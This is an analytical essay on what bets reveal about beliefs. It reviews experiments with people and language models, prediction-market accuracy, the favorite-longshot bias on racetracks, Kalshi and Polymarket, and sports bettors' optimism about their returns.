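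Bets are useful even when subjects can't say how confident they are. Researchers have let three-year-olds bet counters on where a character in a story would go, and have trained rhesus monkeys to bet tokens on their own memory. When Wendy Shields and colleagues let adults bet one, two or three tokens on a decision, they were right more often with two tokens than with one. Someone who cared only about average winnings would have bet three tokens whenever they had any confidence, so the two-token bets contain information that a simple theory of betting would leave out.

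Dienes and Seth suggest a "no-loss" bet to remove the effect of loss aversion. People choose whether to win a prize for being right or for the result of a random draw, and they lose nothing either way. The results didn't depend on risk aversion. When people were equally willing to bet on their own judgment and on the random draw, they still judged the strings more accurately than chance, which suggests that they had some knowledge they weren't aware of.

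But this is the same kind of choice that Heath and Tversky studied. In their experiment, people who felt ignorant often preferred the lottery to betting on their own answer, even when they thought both were equally likely to win. A student with a faint sense of the hidden rules may choose the random draw for the same reason, even though the no-loss bet removes the effect of risk aversion. A researcher would then underestimate what the student knows.

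### Bets by language models

Researchers can also ask language models for both probabilities and bets. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others had answered each of 100 math and logic questions correctly. In some runs, the predicting models only said yes or no. In others, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 play coins on each prediction at even odds. Each run had four rounds of 150 predictions. In the betting runs, each model started with a million coins and could not stake more in a round than it had left.

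The predictions were right 81.5 percent of the time with betting and 79.1 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The size of the bets was more informative, as the table shows.

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 99% |

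Part of this pattern comes from the design. In the first round, a model could stake at most about 6,700 coins per prediction on average. By the last round, the average model had enough coins to stake nearly 29,000 on each. Accuracy rose over the same period, from 75 to 87 percent, as the models saw earlier results. Larger stakes would therefore go with better accuracy even if a model divided its coins equally among its predictions in each round.

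That can't explain an accuracy of 99 percent, which is higher than the average in any round. But four of the six answering models were right on 90 to 97 percent of the questions. A predicting model could be right about 94 percent of the time by placing its largest bets on those four models, without judging the individual questions. The stakes seem to contain information about confidence, but less about each question than the table suggests.

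The stakes are also difficult to convert into probabilities. The models were told to finish with as many coins as possible. A risk-neutral bettor would have put 100,000 coins on each of about ten predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the rest, but the models spread their stakes more like cautious bettors. Predictions backed by 1,000 coins or less were still right 74 percent of the time, so a tiny stake didn't mean that a model thought its prediction was no better than a coin toss. The stakes are better for ranking predictions than for measuring how likely each is to be right. Todasco didn't ask for percentages, so the experiment can't show whether a stake is more informative than a stated probability.

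Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied a simpler decision, whether to answer a question at all. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option, declining to answer. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option in the first round, adjusted to match how often such answers were right.

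GPT-4o declined 56.6 percent of the questions. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 percent. A bettor would have the same threshold if a wrong answer cost 3.3 times as much as a right answer earned. However, the instructions included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", so the threshold may come from the wording as much as from the model.

To test whether confidence caused these decisions, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and used the difference to push the model toward high or low confidence. The model declined to answer 66.5 percent of questions when pushed hardest toward low confidence, and 7.0 percent when pushed hardest toward high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence, and about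 a quarter from changes in how much confidence the model needed before it would answer. These two changes correspond roughly to changes in a human bettor's belief and caution.

The models also rated their own confidence in words. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the calculated probabilities did, but they helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. A researcher who uses only one of the two measures will therefore miss part of what influences the model's choices.

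Betting can also show whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall within various ranges, putting each question in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers, using de Finetti's result that a guaranteed profit is possible whenever the probabilities are incoherent.

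In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges, but 0.8167 to their combined range. Someone who buys a third of a $1 ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes about 1.1 cents whatever happens. Across the models, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to almost 20 cents for each dollar of tickets bought or sold. Adding irrelevant details to a question could make the incoherence about ten times worse.

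The models with more coherent forecasts tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't make a forecast accurate. A model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent would be coherent but badly wrong.

These results make it harder to infer a model's belief from a single bet, because an irrelevant detail that changes the probability a model states may also change its stake. A researcher could then infer a different belief from each version of the question. Andrews and Sarkar treated the stated probabilities as prices but never had the models trade at them, so a model might still refuse some of the bets that would guarantee it a loss. Offering the model those bets in new sessions, with the same wording, would show whether it acts on the probabilities it states.

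## Evidence from forecasting tournaments and betting markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 60 cents, many people read the price as a 60 percent chance. A market therefore seems to let us infer people's beliefs from their bets alone. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* by asking traders what they believed every time they placed an order.

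### Traders who also stated their beliefs

The traders took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The researchers randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether China would seize control of the Second Thomas Shoal before 2014. A share was worth 100 in the end if the event happened and nothing if it didn't. Before confirming an order, traders had to state the probability of the event on a scale from 0 to 100. The prices and the stated beliefs therefore came from the same people, who had the same information each time.

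Most orders agreed with the traders' stated beliefs. In 16 percent of orders, the trader should have expected to lose money by their own estimate, for example when they offered $65 for a share while giving the event a 45 percent chance. This happened more often when traders were reversing an earlier position (28 percent) than when opening a new one (13 percent). Traders whose stated beliefs were more accurate tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.55.

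Dana and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, a quadratic scoring rule that adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.5. The table shows the average scores.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20 percent of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
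| The same, made more extreme | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the 0.210 forecast | 0.210 |

The researchers chose these adjustments using data from earlier years. To make a forecast more extreme, they doubled its log odds, which turns 0.7 into about 0.84. This is the weighting function used earlier with b = 1 and γ = 2, so it does the opposite of typical probability weighting. They did this because random errors push individual answers toward the middle of the scale, and because each person leaves out what the others know.

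The adjusted beliefs did slightly better than prices, but the difference could be due to chance. The combined forecast had the same average score as the adjusted beliefs but beat the price more consistently, on 85 percent of the questions. Its advantage over the price was statistically significant. Dana and colleagues conclude that the stated beliefs contained information that market prices did not reflect.

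That is probably right, but some of the gain may arise because averaging two imperfect measurements cancels some of their errors, even if both contain the same information. The price on a given day was the last trade before midnight, which could reflect one person's whim, while the adjusted forecast drew on many people's answers. A closer comparison of bets and reports would apply the same adjustments to the prices people offered.

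The adjusted beliefs helped most when the outcome was a long way off. In the first half of a question's life, they scored 0.232 and prices scored 0.271 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 compared with 0.191. Traders' reluctance to tie up funds for months may explain at most part of the early advantage, since it would keep prices away from 0 and 100. Most of that advantage came from better separation between events that would happen and those that wouldn't.

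An obvious objection is that the market used play money. Traders who took part in at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card regardless of how well they did. They competed for places on a leaderboard and in an elite group of "superforecasters". Dana and colleagues reply that markets without financial rewards have worked well elsewhere. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention a comparison using NFL games in which play-money prices were about as accurate as real-money prices.

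This is a good defense of the prices, but a weaker one of the individual bets behind them. As with the football fans, competing on a leaderboard may have encouraged traders to bet heavily regardless of their beliefs. Trading was also very unequal, with the 50 most active traders ordering 70 percent of all shares. The study compares beliefs with prices, and doesn't show whether a trader who bought 200 shares was more confident than one who bought 20.

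### Markets against polls

In an earlier experiment from the same project, Atanasov and colleagues assigned people to trade or to state probabilities, but not both (*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, 2017). More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on earnings, while the others answered polls, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the results for calibration. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions. The market's lead over the simple average therefore does not by itself show that bets reveal more than answers do.

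Much of the market's lead over a simple average therefore seems to come from how it combines opinions. Traders who have done well have more to bet with, and a price can change within minutes of news, while a simple average gives old and new answers the same weight. However, the winning polls also let people work together, in teams of up to 15 according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. Some of their advantage may have come from discussion, a factor that Dana and colleagues' later design ruled out by taking both measures from the same traders.

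### Why a price need not equal the average belief

Every "yes" contract needs someone to take the other side. If "yes" costs 60 cents, the person betting on "no" puts in 40 cents, and the winner takes the dollar. The price therefore equals the share of the money staked on "yes". It depends on the size of the stakes as well as on beliefs.

Suppose three traders put Seattle's probability of covering the spread at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.6. The table shows the price at which the money on the two sides balances, depending on how the traders choose their stakes and how much money they have.

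| How traders choose stakes | Each has $100 | The most confident has $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, so they stake everything | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Logarithmic utility (r = 1) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| More cautious (r = 2) | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The price ranges from 0.50 to 0.77, even though none of the beliefs change. At a price of 0.75, the trader with $400 and logarithmic utility stakes $240 on Seattle, while the other two stake about $47 and $33 against it. The price is 0.75 because three-quarters of the money staked is on Seattle.

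Wolfers and Zitzewitz show why logarithmic utility gives such neat results. A trader with wealth y and belief q who faces a price π buys

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, and a negative number means betting on "no". Since x rises in a straight line with q, the purchases cancel out when the price equals the average belief, weighted by each trader's wealth. Steven Gjerstad reached the same conclusion independently in work on *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*.

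Both were replying to the economist Charles Manski, who had asked why anyone should treat a price as a probability. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that traders are risk-neutral and that their budgets are unrelated to their beliefs. Everyone then stakes their whole budget on one side, so the share of money on "yes" is simply the share of traders whose belief is above the price:

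π = P(q > π)

At a price of 0.33, a third of the traders believe the chance is higher than 0.33 and two-thirds believe it is lower. Their average belief could be anywhere between 0.11 and 0.55. It is close to 0.11 if the buyers' beliefs are barely above 0.33 and everyone else thinks the event is impossible, and close to 0.55 if the buyers are certain the event will happen and everyone else's beliefs are just below 0.33. At a price of π, the average lies between π² and 2π − π². This range is widest at a price of 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.75.

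Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's result a worst case. When they spread traders' beliefs evenly over a 10-percentage-point range, the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief, except when traders were risk-neutral. They also find that prices near 0.5 are the most trustworthy, whereas Manski finds them the least informative. The two results are compatible because Manski allows any pattern of beliefs, including extreme splits, while Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume more ordinary patterns that are roughly symmetrical when the price is near 0.5.

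On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and in polls about 62 percent of people thought Bush was the more likely winner. Under every utility function and pattern of belief tested, these figures implied that people on average put the probability of a Bush win between 0.54 and 0.59.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had about 1.4 million probabilities from a free contest in which people forecast NFL games under a quadratic scoring rule. Market prices for the same games were close to the average forecast but slightly more extreme. Very cautious traders would produce this pattern because they bet little unless their belief is far from the price, which gives people with extreme views more influence. An r of about 5 fitted best. When they compared a survey of consumers' stock market expectations with option prices, an r of 1 or 2 fitted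 best. They warn that this isn't a robust way to measure risk aversion, and the people who gave their beliefs weren't necessarily the people trading.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) dismisses Manski's point as "something of a red herring", because a price can be an excellent forecast without being anyone's average belief. This is a fair reply for people who only want a forecast, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what traders believe. After reading the replies, Manski concluded that the price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

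### The favorite-longshot bias

The probabilities implied by prices also differ from how often events happen. Since 1949, researchers have found that bets on unlikely winners (longshots) lose more per dollar than bets on favorites. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured this in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* using 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. Betting at random lost 23 percent of the money staked, betting on the favorite in every race lost 5.5 percent, and betting on horses at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61 percent.

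Economists have two main kinds of explanation. Bettors may know the real chances but enjoy risk, and so accept a worse average return for a chance at a big win. Or they may care only about average winnings but treat small chances as larger than they are. Ordinary bets on the winner can't show which is right, because each theory can fit them perfectly with a suitable curve for how bettors value money (in the first theory) or weight probabilities (in the second).

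Snowberg and Wolfers distinguished between the theories using more complicated bets. In an exacta, the bettor must name the first two horses in the right order. Suppose the odds on horse A winning are 4 to 1 and, if A wins, the odds on horse B coming second are 9 to 1. A dollar bet on A would become $5, and betting that $5 on B would turn it into $50. If bettors misweight each chance separately, the exacta should pay 49 to 1.

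If bettors love risk, they care about the final payoff and will accept shorter odds for a chance at such a large one. With the exponential utility function that Snowberg and Wolfers found to fit the ordinary bets reasonably well, the exacta would pay only about 39 to 1. Snowberg and Wolfers compared both theories' predictions with actual prices for exactas and similar bets, and the predictions of the theory based on probabilities were closer.

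This is good evidence that the bias comes from how bettors treat probabilities. It also counts against some explanations based on enjoyment. For example, if bettors like longshots for the bragging rights, and those depend only on the size of the win, they make the same choices as bettors who love risk. But the test can't distinguish bettors who misjudge the chances from those who judge them correctly but give them the wrong weight. Snowberg and Wolfers use the term "misperceptions", but note that the same curve can describe a preference for certain types of gamble.

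The weighting at the racetrack is also much milder than in the laboratory. In the formula Snowberg and Wolfers fit to the races, a 5 percent chance counts as about 6 percent, compared with nearly 11 in the laboratory, and a 90 percent chance counts as about 88 percent, compared with 72. A football fan with racetrack weights would start betting on Seattle at a belief of 0.51 instead of 0.64. These weights may not suit someone who has just been handed a bonus, because racegoers chose to be at the track and prices reflect the money of professionals as well as casual bettors.

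Snowberg and Wolfers found no significant difference between betting in the last race of the day and betting in the others. Some researchers had thought that losing bettors would take bigger risks in the last race to win their money back, as loss aversion might predict, and earlier studies with small samples seemed to show this.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

The bias persists in newer markets, which have produced far more data. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts traded from 2021 to April 2025 on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Prices predicted outcomes well, and became more accurate as the outcome approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit on average.

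Such large losses can come from small errors. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, its buyers lose 40 percent of their money on average. The people on the other side pay 95 cents, win 97 percent of the time and gain about 2 percent.

Bürgi and colleagues could also see who had proposed each trade. People who accepted someone else's offer lost 31 percent on average, and people who made the offers lost 10 percent. To explain these results, the researchers built a model in which traders disagree and those with the most extreme beliefs accept offers right away. The model fit the data only when traders' average belief was also shifted 6 to 12 percent of the way from the true probability toward one half. With a 9 percent shift, traders would on average treat a true chance of 5 percent as about 9 percent.

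In this model, the error is in people's beliefs, but a trader who knew the chance was 5 percent and gave it a decision weight of 9 percent would make the same trades. The model also assumes that everyone trades the same amount, because the typical Kalshi trade is small (the median is $35) and Bürgi and colleagues doubt that people choose their stakes by the Kelly rule. The bias was strongest among the fifth of contracts with the largest average trades, so larger stakes weren't a sign of better judgment.

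In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". Some traders may have thought the events were likely, but others may just have found it more natural to bet that something would happen, in which case their bets would overstate their beliefs.

On Polymarket, a larger and less regulated rival, the size of the bias depends on how the purchases are weighted. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, analyzed about 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. When they pooled all purchases below 10 cents, buyers lost 19.3 percent, although the margin of error included a small gain. When they weighted each contract equally, buyers lost 6.3 percent. When they grouped related contracts, such as those on the different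 candidates in an election, and weighted each group equally, buyers gained 4.1 percent.

Longshots lost money and favorites made money in politics and cryptocurrency, whether the researchers counted contracts or dollars, but there was no such pattern in sports. A researcher who used the racetrack results to correct bets on a Polymarket football game could therefore be correcting for a bias those bets don't have.

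Longshot losses were largest, at almost 29 percent, in the contracts that people had already traded most. This fits a theory by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen in which nobody misweights probabilities. When many people with independent information back a favorite, their agreement is stronger evidence than the odds reflect, because odds depend only on the share of money on each side. Favorites therefore win more often than the odds imply.

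Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also identified the tenth of accounts that had been most prone to buying longshots, after adjusting for differences such as trading volume and choice of subject. Six months later, 30 percent of those they could classify again were still in the top tenth, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. The original top tenth lost about 22 percent on longshots in the month after classification, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. Buying longshots seems to be a lasting habit for some people, but these results don't show whether they are optimistic or simply like big payoffs.

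Traders can also sell before the outcome is known, so someone who buys a longshot may not expect it to win. Among longshot purchases that the researchers could track throughout, the market price a day later was on average 6.6 percent above what the buyers had paid. Buyers who held until the end would have lost 36 percent. Someone who bought to resell may have had an accurate belief about the event and a separate belief about what other traders would pay. It isn't clear how many buyers could have sold at those prices, but we can't tell from the trade alone which belief motivated it.

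### What sports bettors expect to win

A more direct way to study the beliefs behind bets is to ask bettors how much they expect to win, then compare their answers with their results. *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) did this with 444 frequent bettors in the United States. The bettors linked their accounts at the main betting companies to the study, so the researchers could see their bets. At the start of each of two 30-day periods in 2024, the bettors predicted how much they would gain or lose for every $100 they bet.

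On average, the bettors expected to break even, but they lost 7.5 cents per dollar. At even odds, that is the difference between winning 50 percent of bets and winning about 46 percent. Many of them preferred longer odds, and for the median bettor the average bet paid back 4.6 times the stake if it won. At those odds, a bettor who overestimates the chance of winning by less than 2 percentage points would lose as much.

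Bettors differed widely around the average. Brown and colleagues estimate that 9 percent were too pessimistic, while 10 percent overestimated their returns by more than 20 cents per dollar. Bettors who put a large share of their money on parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen, overestimated their returns by 18 cents per dollar more than other bettors did. They did much worse than the others but didn't expect to. The researchers couldn't rule out that bettors who rarely used parlays had accurate expectations on average.

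Bettors seem to have known how they had done in the past and expected to do better. When they recalled their past results, they slightly underestimated how well they had done, and showing them their actual record didn't make their predictions less optimistic. Faulty memory therefore doesn't seem to be the cause of their optimism.

These answers also show that belief can't be the only reason for the bets. A risk-averse person who cares only about money and expects to break even should bet nothing. Yet the median participant was betting $153 a week before the study began. Some participants expected a profit, and 39 percent gave winning money on average as a reason for betting. But 81 percent said betting made watching sports more fun.

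Brown and colleagues treat the value of a bet as the money a person expects to win plus the value of everything else, such as excitement. They also allow for temptation, which makes people bet more in the moment than they would have chosen in advance. They found modest evidence of this, as participants valued a bonus for betting less 12 percent more highly than they would have if they had no trouble with self-control. A researcher who inferred confidence from bet size alone would overestimate the confidence of people who bet more for fun or out of temptation.

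### What field data cannot separate

Suppose a researcher sees someone spend $5 on contracts that cost 5 cents each and pay $1. The table shows four explanations for this purchase. The first three assume logarithmic utility, under which a person stakes a fraction (q − π)/(1 − π) of their funds.

| Explanation | Buyer's belief |
|---|---|
| The buyer has $100 to bet with | 9.8% |
| The buyer has $1,000 to bet with | 5.5% |
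| The buyer has $100 and typical laboratory weighting | 4.3% |
| The buyer expects to lose $2 and thinks the fun is worth it | 3.0% |

The first buyer thinks the event is almost twice as likely as the price implies. The last two think it is less likely than the price implies, and buy anyway. Market records contain the price and the amount, which are the same in all four cases.

More trades alone don't solve the problem. Polymarket's records are organized by account, but one person may use several accounts, and the records don't show how much money the owner has elsewhere. More than a quarter of Brown and colleagues' participants bet over $1,000 a week, and a $50 stake presumably means less to them than to someone who bets $50 a month. Comparing each bet with the person's usual stake would remove some of this difference. But people may also bet more on the games they most enjoy watching, so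 a large stake could reflect excitement as much as confidence.

Researchers can sometimes rule out an explanation by looking at several kinds of bet together. Snowberg and Wolfers could do this with exactas because the same racegoers could choose between exactas and simpler bets on the same horses. But they learned about a typical bettor rather than any particular one, and couldn't separate beliefs from decision weights.

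To separate the effect of beliefs on stakes from other influences, researchers have to ask bettors what they believe. Dana and colleagues asked traders for the probability of each event, but the traders used play money. Brown and colleagues' bettors risked their own money, but they predicted only their average return over a month, which can't show how likely they thought any single bet was to win. A study that asked bettors for a probability each time they staked their own money could show how much of the variation in a person's stakes their beliefs explain.
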